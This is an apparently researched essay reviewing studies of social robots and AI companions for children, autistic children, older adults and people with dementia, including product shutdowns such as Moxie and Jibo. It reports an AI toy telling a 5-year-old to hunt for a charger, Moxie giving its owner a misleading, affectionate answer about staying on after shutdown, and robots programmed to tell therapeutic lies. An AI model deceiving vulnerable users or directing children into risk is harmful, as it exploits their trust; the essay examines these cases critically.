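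The children who met Robovie behaved similarly. At one point Robovie complimented each child on their shoes but wrongly called them orange. Every child remembered the mistake in the interview, but 58% had not corrected it. When Kahn and colleagues asked why, the children most often cited politeness or awkwardness. One child said that they had only just met Robovie and that they "don't want to like embarrass him".

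Those children kept quiet though they knew the robot was wrong, but a child who doesn't know the answer may believe the robot. In a preschool experiment that MIT Media Lab describes, children talked about their favourite animals to two robots. One nodded and smiled at the right moments, while the other was just as expressive but reacted at the wrong ones. Each robot then gave a different name for an unfamiliar animal. Almost all the children believed the robot that had reacted at the right moments, including those who had first chosen to ask the other one. Well-timed reactions are a sensible clue to whether a person is worth listening to, but in a robot they show only that someone programmed the reactions well.

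Suppose Beth's robot tells her that "necessary" has two c's. If she knows better, she may say nothing because she doesn't want to upset the robot. If she isn't sure, she may trust the robot because it has always been attentive, and misspell the word. Either way, her parents would hear no disagreement. They could ask her afterwards whether the robot got anything wrong, and the robot could invite corrections and thank her for them. It could also tell her, truthfully, that corrections don't hurt it.

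These studies are only indirect evidence of how far children yield to a robot. None tested whether children would give up an answer they knew to be right under pressure, and the Robovie study involved a compliment, which is awkward for anyone to correct.

### Autistic children and the rest of the family

Many researchers hope that autistic children can practise social skills with a robot, because it is predictable and patient, and then use those skills with people. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Engagement Is Not Transfer* with 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who already had a Qrobot, a talking desktop robot shaped like a penguin, and had used it for no more than three months. For eight weeks, half the families kept using the robot as usual and half put it out of reach. The table shows average scores at the beginning and end. Higher scores are better, except for anxiety.

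| Measure | Kept the robot | Put it away |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, rated by a parent or guardian | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| Wish for social contact, rated by a parent or guardian | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
| Empathy, rated by a parent or guardian | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 |
| Reading emotions from pictures of eyes, tested on the child | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |

The children who kept the robot became less anxious, which matters a great deal to a family whose child has long tantrums. But the children who lost it improved more at dealing with people. According to one parent, a boy who kept his robot could answer its questions about emotions correctly, yet seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried. A mother whose daughter lost the robot said the girl fetched a blanket, covered her with it and told her to rest.

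The ratings could be biased, because the adults who gave them knew whether the robot had gone and may have expected a change. The eye test is less open to this bias and gave a similar result. It's also unclear what caused the improvement. The robot may have been holding the children back, or its absence may have prompted parents to do more. Eleven of the 18 families who put the robot away and finished the trial said they spent more time reading or playing with their child, though nine also reported more television or tablet use. The trial also compared keeping a familiar robot with losing it, so it can't show how these children would have developed if they had never had one.

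The cause may matter less to a family deciding whether to keep a robot than it does to a scientist. If parents read to their son more when the robot is in a cupboard, the robot is affecting his life, even if it never did anything wrong. Meng and colleagues make a similar argument from their results, that researchers should judge a home robot by what happens in the whole family, including how children approach parents and other children when the robot isn't there. The children who kept Qrobot rated its ease of use 98 out of 100 on average. A company that looked only at that score, or at the fall in anxiety, would have concluded that everything was going well.

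A robot could try to direct a child to other people. Meng and colleagues recommend designing robots to do this and planning for an end to their use. MIT Media Lab describes a vocabulary game that a robot played with children and their parents, in which the robot's presence encouraged parents and children to talk. Beth's robot could similarly finish a story by suggesting that she tell it to her father. If she did, her parents would see a benefit that would not show up in measurements of her time with the robot.

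### AI toys

Some soft toys now use language models, and their owners may be much younger than Robovie's visitors. *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (Rosalsky, 2026) reports a child-development expert's view that such toys hold real promise but could crowd out the human relationships children need most. *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children, aged 5 and 6, who named an AI toy Gremmy, tied a bow round its ear, put it to bed among their other toys and came back to it throughout the day. When its battery ran low, Gremmy told the 5-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting that he ask an adult, and he began searching the house.

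This is one family's experience, and the boy came to no harm, but it shows how a toy with a friendly persona can give orders to a young child without anyone having planned it. "Please find my charger" is a reasonable request to make of an adult, but a 5-year-old who follows it may end up behind a cupboard, next to an electric socket. Shah and Murphy-Reuter suggest that toys should instead send the child to a trusted adult, a change a company could make in an afternoon.

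A sensible test of a toy would focus on moments when a child is likely to do what the toy says. The tester could say goodbye, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps, and count how often the toy tries to prolong the conversation. The tester could also say "nobody likes me" to see whether the toy suggests telling a parent or offers itself as the only friend the child needs. Another test would be to ask the toy where to find matches. The tester would need to repeat each prompt many times, including after an hour of ordinary play, because a language model may answer differently the next time and its persona can fade over a long conversation.

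A toy that answers every question safely is not necessarily good for children, since it could still take the place of a bedtime story. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy briefs and reports on children and AI from 2020 to 2025. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that only about 5% of this work dealt with relationships and attachment. Most discussion has been about privacy, misinformation and other kinds of safety, which are easier to check in a laboratory than a friendship.

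### What a child understands at three, eight and fifteen

Evidence is scarcest for the youngest children. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal's experiment with Tega included only three 3-year-olds, so it provides almost no evidence about that age group. For slightly older children, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which 4- and 5-year-olds rarely thought that a robot dog had biological properties but did think it could perceive and have thoughts or feelings. A 3-year-old probably understands no more than this, so relying on a spoken disclosure such as "I'm only a computer program" would be unwise. Protection has to come from the toy's behavior and from an adult in the room.

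Children do not always become more sceptical of robots as they grow. In a 1995 study that Kahn and colleagues also cite, 5-year-olds said that robots have no brain, while 7- and 11-year-olds thought a robot had one, although not quite like a person's. Older children who met Tega also felt closer to it than younger ones did. Children may need to know something about minds before a robot seems to them to have an interesting one.

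Explanations start to work at age eight. Van Straten and colleagues chose children of 8 and 9 partly because children get better at about this age at telling what is real from what is not, particularly in the media. If Beth is eight, her parents can tell her that her robot has no feelings and expect her to see it as less humanlike, but not to stop liking it. The experiments measured children's beliefs directly after one short meeting, so we don't know whether an explanation given on the first day would still work after the robot had spent a year telling her "I missed you". Her parents, or the robot, would probably have to repeat it.

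Fifteen-year-olds were more doubtful about Robovie than younger children, but many still accepted it as a friend. Kahn and colleagues sorted the children into groups with similar views, and 14 of the 30 fifteen-year-olds fell into the most sceptical group, compared with 11 of the 60 younger children. Yet half of the fifteen-year-olds would have trusted Robovie with a secret. They were also no better at guessing that a person at a computer was controlling it. When the interviewer mentioned that another child had suggested this, 81% of the children disagreed, with no difference between the ages. A teenager may understand that a robot has no feelings and still not know who is listening. In the Chicago study, a researcher stayed within earshot partly in case a child said something that the law required adults to report. At home, there may be nobody listening, or an employee may be listening without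 the child's knowledge.

The transparency experiments included no children older than 10, so we can't tell from them which explanations work for teenagers. There is also little evidence about long-term effects. The longer studies described here lasted about two months or a school term, and the teenagers who discussed Robovie's feelings had known it for 15 minutes. A child who gets a talking toy at three could have had one for twelve years by fifteen. To study the effects of such long exposure, researchers would have to follow families with and without such robots for several years and ask about the children's friends as well as the robot.

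## Older adults and people with dementia

Beth will probably understand her robot better as she grows up, but people with dementia come to understand less over time, so an explanation that works in March may fail by autumn. Most older people don't have dementia, though, and research on robots for older people is hard to interpret without separating three groups. Walter lives alone, runs his own life and knows that Hugo is a machine. His neighbour Frank has mild cognitive impairment, so his memory is worse than is usual for his age, but he still manages everyday life. Frank understands what a robot is, though he may need reminding of what it records. Walter's sister Iris has dementia and lives in a care home. She may agree when told that the seal on her lap is a robot, but ask what it eats ten minutes later.

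Results from one group may not apply to another. *Co-STAR* (2026), a one-week study of an autonomous therapy robot in the homes of people with dementia, notes that only two of the earlier studies it reviews included people with dementia. Most of the others tested people more like Walter or Frank.

### Talking companions for people who live alone

ElliQ is a desktop robot with a screen. It starts conversations, gives reminders and encourages people to ring their families. Agencies for older people, including New York State's, have given it to residents. According to *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, 80% of 173 people who used ElliQ for 30 days agreed that they felt less lonely with it. This figure can't show how they would have felt without the robot, and people who disliked it may have stopped using it before anyone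 asked. An agency's figures have the same weakness if they come only from residents who accepted a robot and kept it.

Dor Skuler, co-founder of the company that makes ElliQ, co-wrote the progress report *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* with Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024). They acknowledge that effective psychological treatments for loneliness already exist, such as cognitive behaviour therapy. A trial comparing ElliQ with one of those treatments would be more useful to an agency than another satisfaction survey.

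Hyodol is a soft South Korean doll with the persona of a loving grandchild. It chats, reminds people about meals and, according to *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot*, asks them to hold its hand after they take their medicine. In *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) followed 278 people in areas with few doctors. Their average age was 81, and 93% lived alone. After about six months, their average depression score had fallen from 6.7 to 5.1 out of 15, and the number at high risk of depression had fallen from 92 to 51. Loneliness fell from 44.0 to 41.3 on a scale from 20 to 80.

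However, the study had no control group, and participants also received home-care visits and video interviews about their mood, which might have helped. The first survey took place in winter and the second between July and November, when many people feel better anyway. Those who chatted most with the Hyodol doll improved most, but feeling better may have made them more talkative. Among the 14 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, no measure changed significantly. Jung and colleagues rightly call their results preliminary.

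The controlled studies are small. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Isolation, loneliness and depression improved more in the group with the robot. The same review cites an analysis of Hyodol users in which the reductions in loneliness and depression were not statistically significant.

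Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, used a stronger design. They randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone in or near Tokyo to receive a small robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks, either immediately or after a wait. But the robot relayed conversations with human operators and family members, and a follow-up paper, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (2026), calls it "operator-mediated". Any drop in loneliness may therefore have come from contact with those people, so the trial can't show whether Walter would benefit from a robot that talks by itself.

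There is even less evidence on companions that run on large language models. The same scoping review describes interviews with 17 older people in London and 8 people with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about one such robot. They liked the idea of companionship but complained about delays, awkward turn-taking and shallow conversation, and worried that the robot would replace human contact. Long-term evidence is also missing. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (2026) found eight studies of AI and robot programmes, with 611 participants, and none of the programmes lasted longer than 12 weeks.

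### What older people say they want

Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, asked 825 American adults in June 2020 to imagine being lonely and having an artificial companion that could talk. Among those over 64, 76% thought the companion would probably or definitely not make them feel less lonely, compared with 58% of younger people. The researchers also asked how they would feel if they had dementia and their main carer let them believe the companion was human. Of those over 64, 73% said they would be uncomfortable, and about half said they would be very uncomfortable.

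Respondents were guessing about a machine that most had presumably never used, and the sample was 95% white and unusually well educated. Believing that a companion is human is also a bigger mistake than believing that a robot seal enjoys a cuddle, so the answers don't show what these people would think of Paro. But the answers are evidence against assuming that older people will welcome a robot because they are lonely. In the comments, people most often raised privacy, and many said that machines could not or should not replace human contact. One said such companions offer "the illusion of intimacy without actual intimacy".

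However, not all older people want plainer robots. *Robotic Pet Use Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* cites a study in which older people cared more than roboticists did about lifelike behaviour and personalisation. They may want a robot pet to respond convincingly but object if a carer lets them mistake a machine for a person.

### Paro against the same seal switched off

The largest trial with people who have dementia tested Paro, a robotic baby seal. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, studied 415 residents of 28 care facilities in Queensland, Australia, in 2014 and 2015. They randomly assigned each facility to one of three groups. The first group had Paro, which worked without an operator, for 15 minutes three times a week for ten weeks. The second had the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and the third had usual care.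 A research assistant introduced the seal with a script and then left the resident to do as they liked with it.

Researchers filmed the residents and scored how long they showed each emotion or looked at the seal. The table shows how much the average scores rose from the 15 minutes before a session to the 15 minutes with the seal. For usual care, it compares the two halves of an ordinary half-hour.

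| Week | Looking at the seal: on | Looking at the seal: off | Pleasure: on | Pleasure: off | Pleasure: usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 21.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 20.8 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Paro's responses had a more lasting effect on people's attention than on their pleasure. The working seal held attention about twice as well as the switched-off one in weeks 1 and 5 and nearly two and a half times as well in week 10, and people talked to it a little more. But its advantage in pleasure shrank from 5.5 points in week 1 to 1.2 in week 10, and was statistically significant only in week 1.

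In the main analysis, the working seal raised pleasure by 1.12 points more than usual care did, and the switched-off one by 0.32. The difference between the two seals was 0.79 points (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 1.74). The best guess is that most of the extra pleasure came from Paro's responses, but the trial can't rule out that none of it did. For agitation, the soft object itself seems to have accounted for more of the improvement. Agitation on film improved by 3.33 points more than under usual care with the working seal and by 2.05 with the switched-off one, although only the first result was statistically significant. Care staff also rated agitation on a questionnaire, and their ratings showed no difference between any of the groups.

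Compared with usual care, the working seal's effect on pleasure was fairly large in the first week but small by the tenth. Its other benefits for mood and agitation were small throughout, and almost nothing remained five weeks after the sessions stopped. Residents with the working seal also showed more anger than those with usual care in weeks 1 and 5, though a few residents accounted for much of this. Some were angry because Paro interrupted them, and others because someone took it away. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be enough when money is short.

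The comparison isolates only a simple part of a persona. Paro moves, blinks and makes seal noises, but it doesn't talk, so it can't tell people it missed them. A similar trial comparing a talking Hyodol with a silent one would show how much the grandchild's conversation adds to the doll, but none of the studies described here did this.

Later trials haven't much strengthened the case for robots. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials from 2015 to 2024, with 2,476 patients of all ages. Of seven outcomes, only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as delusions and apathy, improved significantly. That improvement was no longer significant in five of six checks that each left out a different trial. They conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support routine use.

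The robots may also be least effective for the people whose carers need the most help. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study of Paro in which people with less cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited more.

### One character or several

Iris taught literature for thirty years, and some afternoons she thinks she still does. Her robot could keep the same persona every day, or it could play whoever she takes it for.

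A stable persona may help people with dementia because they can have trouble keeping track of change, and a familiar voice and routine give them less to work out. *Factors Influencing Conversational Engagement in Robot-Delivered Individual Cognitive Stimulation Therapy (iCST)* (2026) describes a robot that eight people with dementia used at home. The robot follows a routine in which it greets the person, gives the day, date and time, explains the activity and reassures them that it isn't a test. The routine is sensible, but the study did not compare it with a less predictable one.

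Reminders of the time or date stop helping some people with dementia. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), one caregiver suggested that a robot could tell someone at night that it's dark and not yet time to get up. But another said that telling a man the time of day "doesn't work anymore". If a woman with dementia is sure she has a class to teach, a robot that repeats the date may only upset her.

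A robot that took on roles could reply to a teacher as one of her pupils. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025), a review of 26 studies with 558 participants, found that people with dementia already give robots such roles. One person treated Telenoid, a robot through which a human operator spoke, as a student and fetched books from the shelf to discuss with it. Another switched between giving a robot called Sanne stern orders and calling herself its "Mama".

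In both cases the person supplied the role. Sanne didn't have to pretend to be a child, and when the woman's idea of it changed, the robot had nothing to correct. But if a robot tells Iris, "Yes, Miss, I've finished my essay," and she returns to the present halfway through the conversation, she will find a machine impersonating a pupil, which could confuse or humiliate her. The robot would also have to work out from what she says which decade she thinks she is in. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025), in *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, found that their robot's speech recognition frequently failed to understand people with dementia.

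So a steady persona that claims little about itself probably suits Iris better than one that changes roles. It could keep its own name and voice and ask which poems her class likes best. The question makes sense whether she thinks she is teaching today or remembers she retired. This is only a reasoned guess, because none of these studies compared a steady persona with one that changes roles.

### Therapeutic lying

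Human carers face a similar choice. Suppose Iris's husband died six years ago, and she asks her niece Ruth when he will be home. If Ruth tells the truth, Iris may grieve as if hearing it for the first time. Ruth could instead ask what he likes for supper, or say he's on his way. Carers call the last option therapeutic lying when it is meant to spare the person distress.

Wang and colleagues describe Dresser's scale, which runs from distraction and redirection to outright lies, which are acceptable only as a last resort to prevent harm. One man's wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping, and she felt sure he would soon be back. Other writers add that a defensible lie should protect the person's dignity and suit what they can understand. But carers and researchers have made most of these judgements, and few studies have asked people with dementia how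 they experience such lies.

Many people would extend the same tolerance to robots. Respondents in the survey by Rosero and colleagues approved, on balance, of a robot that told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon. But a lie is a last resort only if someone has tried something gentler and seen it fail. Ruth can see her aunt's face and change course if Iris goes to wait by the window. If a company programs the lie as a standard answer, every robot of that type will give it, even to someone who will then wait until midnight. A robot should therefore stop at redirection and call a carer if that doesn't work.

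Staff also have to decide what to say about the robot. Thirteen studies in the review reported what staff said during sessions. In eight, they explained that it was a machine or described it neutrally, and in five they encouraged the illusion, for example by saying that Paro liked someone. Some did both. The Sparrows would object that comfort based on a delusion doesn't benefit Iris, but her belief may not be settled enough to call a delusion. One person told Paro "I love you" and also said, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet." A resident with a robotic cat recognised it as a robot on some days and took it for a real cat on others.

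Iversen and colleagues (2024), in *Playful framings of social robots in dementia care*, question whether carers should always be transparent when they present robot animals. If a woman with dementia calls a robot seal "darling", her carer gains little by correcting her and can play along without saying anything false. If she asks whether the seal is alive, she wants to know, so the carer should tell her it isn't, even if she asks again the next day.

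### Who agrees and who notices distress

Moyle and colleagues obtained written consent from residents who could give it and from relatives of those who couldn't. They then asked each resident to agree aloud before every session with a robotic seal. Asking each time is a good rule for daily care too, because a resident may like the seal on Monday and not want it on Wednesday. The eight people in the home study could all give informed consent, so we can learn less from it about people with more advanced dementia.

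Relatives may not make the choice the person would have made. In *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, only 20 of 67 younger adults raised any ethical concern about companion robots, whereas most older people in the survey by Berridge and colleagues disliked the deception it described. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the first study used an open question and the second used a direct question about deception. But the gap still gives Frank a reason to write down his wishes now, while he can explain them. He could say whether he would mind carers letting him think a robot cat was real, and who may hear his conversations.

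Frank's statement should guide his carers but not bind them completely. Some of Berridge's respondents said they couldn't predict how they would feel with dementia, and 16 expected to have no opinion or not to care. If Frank asks carers never to give him a robot pet but later reaches for one and smiles, they have to weigh both his earlier request and his reaction.

Users should also know what information a companion robot shares. Hyodol, a companion doll, sends its monitoring data to guardians and local welfare centres. In *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* (2026), researchers used data from the doll to flag people at risk of depression. The method found most of them but also raised many false alarms. Early help could be valuable, but someone who confides in a robot presented as a grandchild may not expect it to report to a health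 centre.

Software is also a poor substitute for someone in the room. Some residents in the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed thought a robotic cat's meows were requests and became distressed when they couldn't meet them. A carer who noticed could turn the sound off. A helper was present in 20 of the 22 studies that reported whether there was one, so there is little evidence about leaving people with dementia alone with a robot. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes an LLM robot at several dementia-care sites, with caregivers kept involved to watch for distress, wandering attention and fatigue. Carers should also check on residents after the robot has gone, since a resident may still worry about whether anyone has fed the robot.

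### Whether robots replace visits

Moyle and colleagues say that Paro should fill the times when staff are busy, not replace staff time. Kim and Jeon likewise recommend robots as an addition to human care, with someone there to help. But a care home may buy robots because it can't find staff. One caregiver in the interviews about disorientation said there weren't enough people for the work and that "something else has to help".

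Whether Iris benefits from a robot depends on what she would have had without it. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (2026) quotes Jecker's argument that during a pandemic, robots provide companionship where it is lacking. Outside the sessions, most residents in the Paro trial were probably sitting, wandering, lying down or asleep, so time with the robot seal replaced little. If the home bought ten seals and then dismissed the woman who runs the singing group, Iris would be worse off, even if she enjoyed every session with a seal.

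A home could record how many minutes of human company each resident gets in the month before the robots arrive and again six months later. It should count conversation separately from washing and dressing, because a robot can free staff to talk with residents or give managers a reason to employ fewer staff. Ruth could keep a similar record of her visits to Walter to see whether she visits less, as the Sharkeys worry families might.

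### Whether childlike personas demean adults

*Bambole, umanoidi e badanti artificiali* (Fontanelli, 2026) describes an old woman in a Seoul care home holding a robot doll that asks in a childlike voice how she feels and urges her to eat and take her medicine. Many people would find this demeaning, but their reasons could differ. Some might object that the robot resembles a child, and others that it treats the woman as one.

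Hyodol's persona makes its user the grandparent, which is a senior role. Users knit clothes for it and tuck it in at night, and those in the study by Jung and colleagues rated their satisfaction at 3.2 out of 4. Looking after something may be a welcome change for someone who has spent years receiving care. ElliQ doesn't have a childlike persona, yet some people have found it patronising, rude or intrusive because it starts conversations so often. A childlike appearance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a robot to demean someone.

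The satisfaction figure comes from people who had accepted the doll and wanted further help, so it doesn't cover those who would have refused it. Walter might well be insulted if his doctor offered him a doll. Jung and colleagues also suspect that the persona's success depends on how a culture values family.

The risk is greater when the person can't treat the role as a game. In one study in the review, staff presented a crying robot as a baby and asked residents to look after it. One resident worried that she couldn't breastfeed it, and another, who had severe dementia, seemed to be checking its nappy. They had taken on a responsibility they couldn't fulfil. If Iris enjoys rocking a doll, staff can let her, but they shouldn't give her one that cries until she finds out what it needs.

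## What happens when the robot changes or is withdrawn

A doll no longer depends on its manufacturer once someone has bought it, so Iris could rock the same one for the rest of her life. Hugo, however, can respond to Walter only if its manufacturer stays in business, runs servers, and pays for a language model that it probably licenses from someone else.

Suppose the company makes $100 on each robot it sells, charges no subscription and spends $5 a month keeping the robot running. After 20 months the $100 is gone, and Hugo can keep talking only if the company finds new customers or investors. A subscription would help only while enough people keep paying it.

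The persona may well change before the company fails. If Beth's robot comes from a company with a 90% chance of surviving each year, it has a 59% chance of still working after five years. If the supplier of its language model also has a 70% chance each year of keeping the current version available, and the two risks are independent, the chance that the robot will still be working with the same model after five years is about 10%. The company therefore can't be sure of providing the lasting friendship implied by the persona that greets her every afternoon.

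### How Embodied sold Moxie and then closed

In 2020, the company Embodied released Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten. According to Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'*, Moxie stood 15 inches tall, had an animated face and held open-ended conversations using a large language model on remote servers. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* reports that Embodied made it with autistic children particularly in mind.

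Embodied sold Moxie as a friend. "Our robots become friends to kids," it wrote on the *our story* page of its website. Its sales page, *Your Parental Co-Pilot*, carried a review from a parent whose son had called Moxie his best friend, though the page also described missions meant to get children to engage with other people. According to the design firm fuseproject, the character's backstory is that the Global Robotics Laboratory sends Moxie out as an ambassador to learn how to be a good friend to humans.

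The first Moxie robots cost nearly $1,500 plus a subscription, according to Fortune (2021). A year later the price was $1,000 plus a recurring fee of $39, and Embodied's founder, Paolo Pirjanian, told Fortune (2022) that Moxie would pay for itself in two or three sessions, since a therapy session could cost $600 to $700. His comparison leaves out that a therapist who closes a practice would normally refer a child to a colleague. Embodied's customers had some reason to worry that the company would close, because Ackerman had pointed out before the launch, in *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*, that several makers of home robots had already shut down.

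In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing too, because its lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute. In its *Closing FAQs*, it told families that Moxie would stop working, probably within days, but that it didn't know the date. It couldn't offer refunds, although it would try to prioritise recent customers if the company was sold. It said its terms of service allowed it to stop without notice, and described the warning as a courtesy. It would delete the children's data when it dissolved, or pass the data to a buyer if it found one, and it mentioned no way for families to keep a copy.

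Amazon had recently treated its customers much better. Popular Science reports that when it withdrew its wheeled robot Astro, it refunded the full price of $2,349.99 and added a $300 credit. Amazon could easily afford this, but a company that closes because it has run out of money can't pay refunds.

### How families heard the news

Sara Harrison revisited the shutdown in an August 2026 MIT Technology Review report on robot companions as therapy for autistic and other neurodivergent children. In the passage Longreads reprints, one child wails, "I don't want her to leave," and a parent hopes Embodied will allow "a couple days to say goodbye". CCCB Lab's *Technogrief* describes a video in which a father tells his daughter that the company has run out of money. He adds that a buyer might make Moxie work again and tells her to play with Moxie as much as she can.

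Embodied also gave parents a letter to help explain the closure to their children. It was written as if from the G.R.L., the laboratory in Moxie's backstory. The fictional sender may have made the news gentler, but parents who read the letter aloud had to keep up the story when their child might be asking what was real.

The robot's own answers could be misleading. Popular Science describes a video in which an owner named Heather asks Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf after the shutdown, which would end its ability to chat. Moxie replies that it would like that, because "that way we can keep chatting and have fun together", and then tells her that it loves her too.

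Owners of the Moxie robot proposed ways to save the service, including much higher subscriptions, open-source software and buying the company. Embodied, its maker, had written in its closing notice that Moxie's cloud services "cannot be replicated locally". Within weeks, in a letter headed *OpenMoxie Release*, it offered software that let families run the robot from a computer at home. It told owners that it was critical to install the latest update before its servers closed, which would happen by 30 January 2025. A family that was away that month, or had already put the robot in a cupboard, may not have installed the update in time.

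Embodied released OpenMoxie, although people often call it the owners' project and a community of owners did have to keep it going. Using it required programming skills that most parents don't have, but it shows that a robot like Moxie can work without its manufacturer, which Embodied had just told its customers was impossible. If Embodied had built the software in 2020, it could have made installation simple and tested it with ordinary families.

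In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) studied the shutdown through Embodied's public messages and users' online reactions. They conclude that companies carefully design a child's first meeting with a robot but give far less thought to the last one, and that Embodied left parents to handle the technical work, the explanations and the grief. Parents who post online may be more upset than those who don't, so we can't infer from the study how the average child took the news. The criticism of Embodied doesn't depend on the average child's reaction, because every family received the same notice.

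### Jibo's farewell

Owners of Jibo, a home robot about 30 centimetres tall with a round screen for a face, had gone through something similar in 2019. The robot itself announced the end, and a MetaFilter thread from that October takes its title from the farewell, *I want to say I've really enjoyed our time together* (2019).

People could be sorry to lose Jibo without having been devoted to it. Taipei Times (2019) reported on Christal White, a Texan who had become annoyed with her Jibo for interrupting conference calls. She and her husband were already thinking of moving it to the guest bedroom, yet its "death" still affected her. In Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*, an owner who worked from home had liked having someone ask how they were doing at lunchtime. But a reader in the MetaFilter thread wrote, "I miss you, Google Reader," about a news service with no face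 or voice. Part of what people lose is a routine, which is easier for a replacement to provide than friendship.

Jibo gave the news to whoever was in the room, whereas Embodied wrote to parents, who could decide when and how to tell their children. Embodied's way seems better for children. Walter lives alone, so the company would need to tell him directly. It should probably tell Ruth too, because Hugo reminds Walter to take his tablets.

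### Whom people hold responsible

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of clips of children upset about Moxie, then asked them in open questions who was responsible for the children's suffering. Participants most often named the company, but many also named parents, developers, marketers or the government. Democrats tended to criticise the company's planning, while Republicans tended to criticise the parents who had let their children become so dependent. Participants with children talked about how to guide a child through the loss, while those without were more inclined to ask why anyone had bought the robot.

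They were almost evenly divided over whether the service should have to continue, and many were unsure. Supporters suggested a final update that would preserve basic functions, or a fee of $10 a month. Opponents asked who would pay for a bankrupt company's servers, and some thought the children were better off without the robot or could learn from losing it.

The researchers had chosen the clips because they showed distress, and none of the participants was recruited as a Moxie owner. With only 72 people, the differences between political groups are suggestive at best. But the opponents were right to ask about money, because an order to keep the servers running would do little good if the company couldn't pay for them. Yang and colleagues sensibly suggest that companies arrange insurance or set money aside before they sell such robots.

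### What people make of a robot that stops

A robot's last movement can upset people even if the robot has no name, face or voice. In *It was Tragic* (2025), Oberlender and Erel had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes beside an industrial robot arm. A hidden operator made the arm lean and nod as if it were interested. A researcher then asked each student to turn the arm off. For half of them, the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed, while for the others it folded slowly inwards before the motors stopped.

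Of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse, 17 described it in negative terms such as "dying". Only 3 of the 20 who saw it fold up did so, and most of the rest said something like "going to sleep". "Dying" may be partly a figure of speech, since people say the same of phone batteries, but 11 of the 14 students who discussed how they felt about the collapse described a negative reaction. The experiment shows that a sudden stop can be unpleasant, but it doesn't show grief, since the students had known the arm for only two minutes.

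The slow movement also made the arm seem more alive (3.09 against 2.68 on the questionnaire) and more intelligent (3.61 against 3.05). Using slow movement to make a robot's end less upsetting may therefore strengthen the impression that something living has ended.

Families can also retire a robot gradually. In 2021 researchers gave 20 families with preschool children an owl-shaped robot called Luka, which reads picture books aloud. Zhao's *'One child called the robot "my little brother"'* reports that four years later 18 of 19 families still had it, although the children had outgrown its books. Some kept it charged or played music on it. One family passed it on to a younger cousin in something like a retirement ceremony, and some parents admitted they were keeping it more for themselves than for their children.

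These families had received Luka through a study, and keeping a small owl on a shelf takes no effort, so the 18 robots they kept are weak evidence of deep attachment. The interviews are more informative because they describe children who found new uses for Luka, such as teaching it or soothing a younger sibling with it, and who stopped needing it at their own pace. Luka doesn't converse freely, so it had also led them to expect less. Moxie's owners could keep their robot on a shelf too, but the company had decided when it would stop talking.

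### When the persona changes but stays available

The evidence on altered personas comes mainly from chatbots. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and users complained that their companions had become cold or hollow. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites research by Zhang and colleagues, who found depression and traumatic responses after the update. Some users described the companion as "lobotomized" or "like a stranger". Nothing had visibly ended, since they could still open the app and find a companion with the same name.

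Poonsiriwong and colleagues then examined how people make sense of such changes. They collected 307,717 posts from five Reddit communities, used a language model to find those about endings or disruptive changes, and analysed about 800 of them. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the software. They believed that the company had done something to "her", and that they might be able to rescue her by moving her old conversations to another service.

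People who thought they could reverse the change tended to keep trying. One user repeatedly loaded archived conversations into a chatbot, watched the character fail again, and called this a "cyclical sequence of pain". People who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. This evidence comes from posts by people who chose to write about their companions, and robot owners may react differently. It also doesn't establish that hope prevented anyone from moving on, because the most attached users may have been both more hopeful and slower to recover.

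Still, the finding gives companies a reason to be clear about whether an ending is final. Embodied told families that it was looking for a new home for Moxie but might not find one. This was presumably true, and the father in the video passed it on accurately. But a child who hears this may ask every morning whether someone has bought the company yet. A company in this position could name a date after which families should assume that the robot won't come back.

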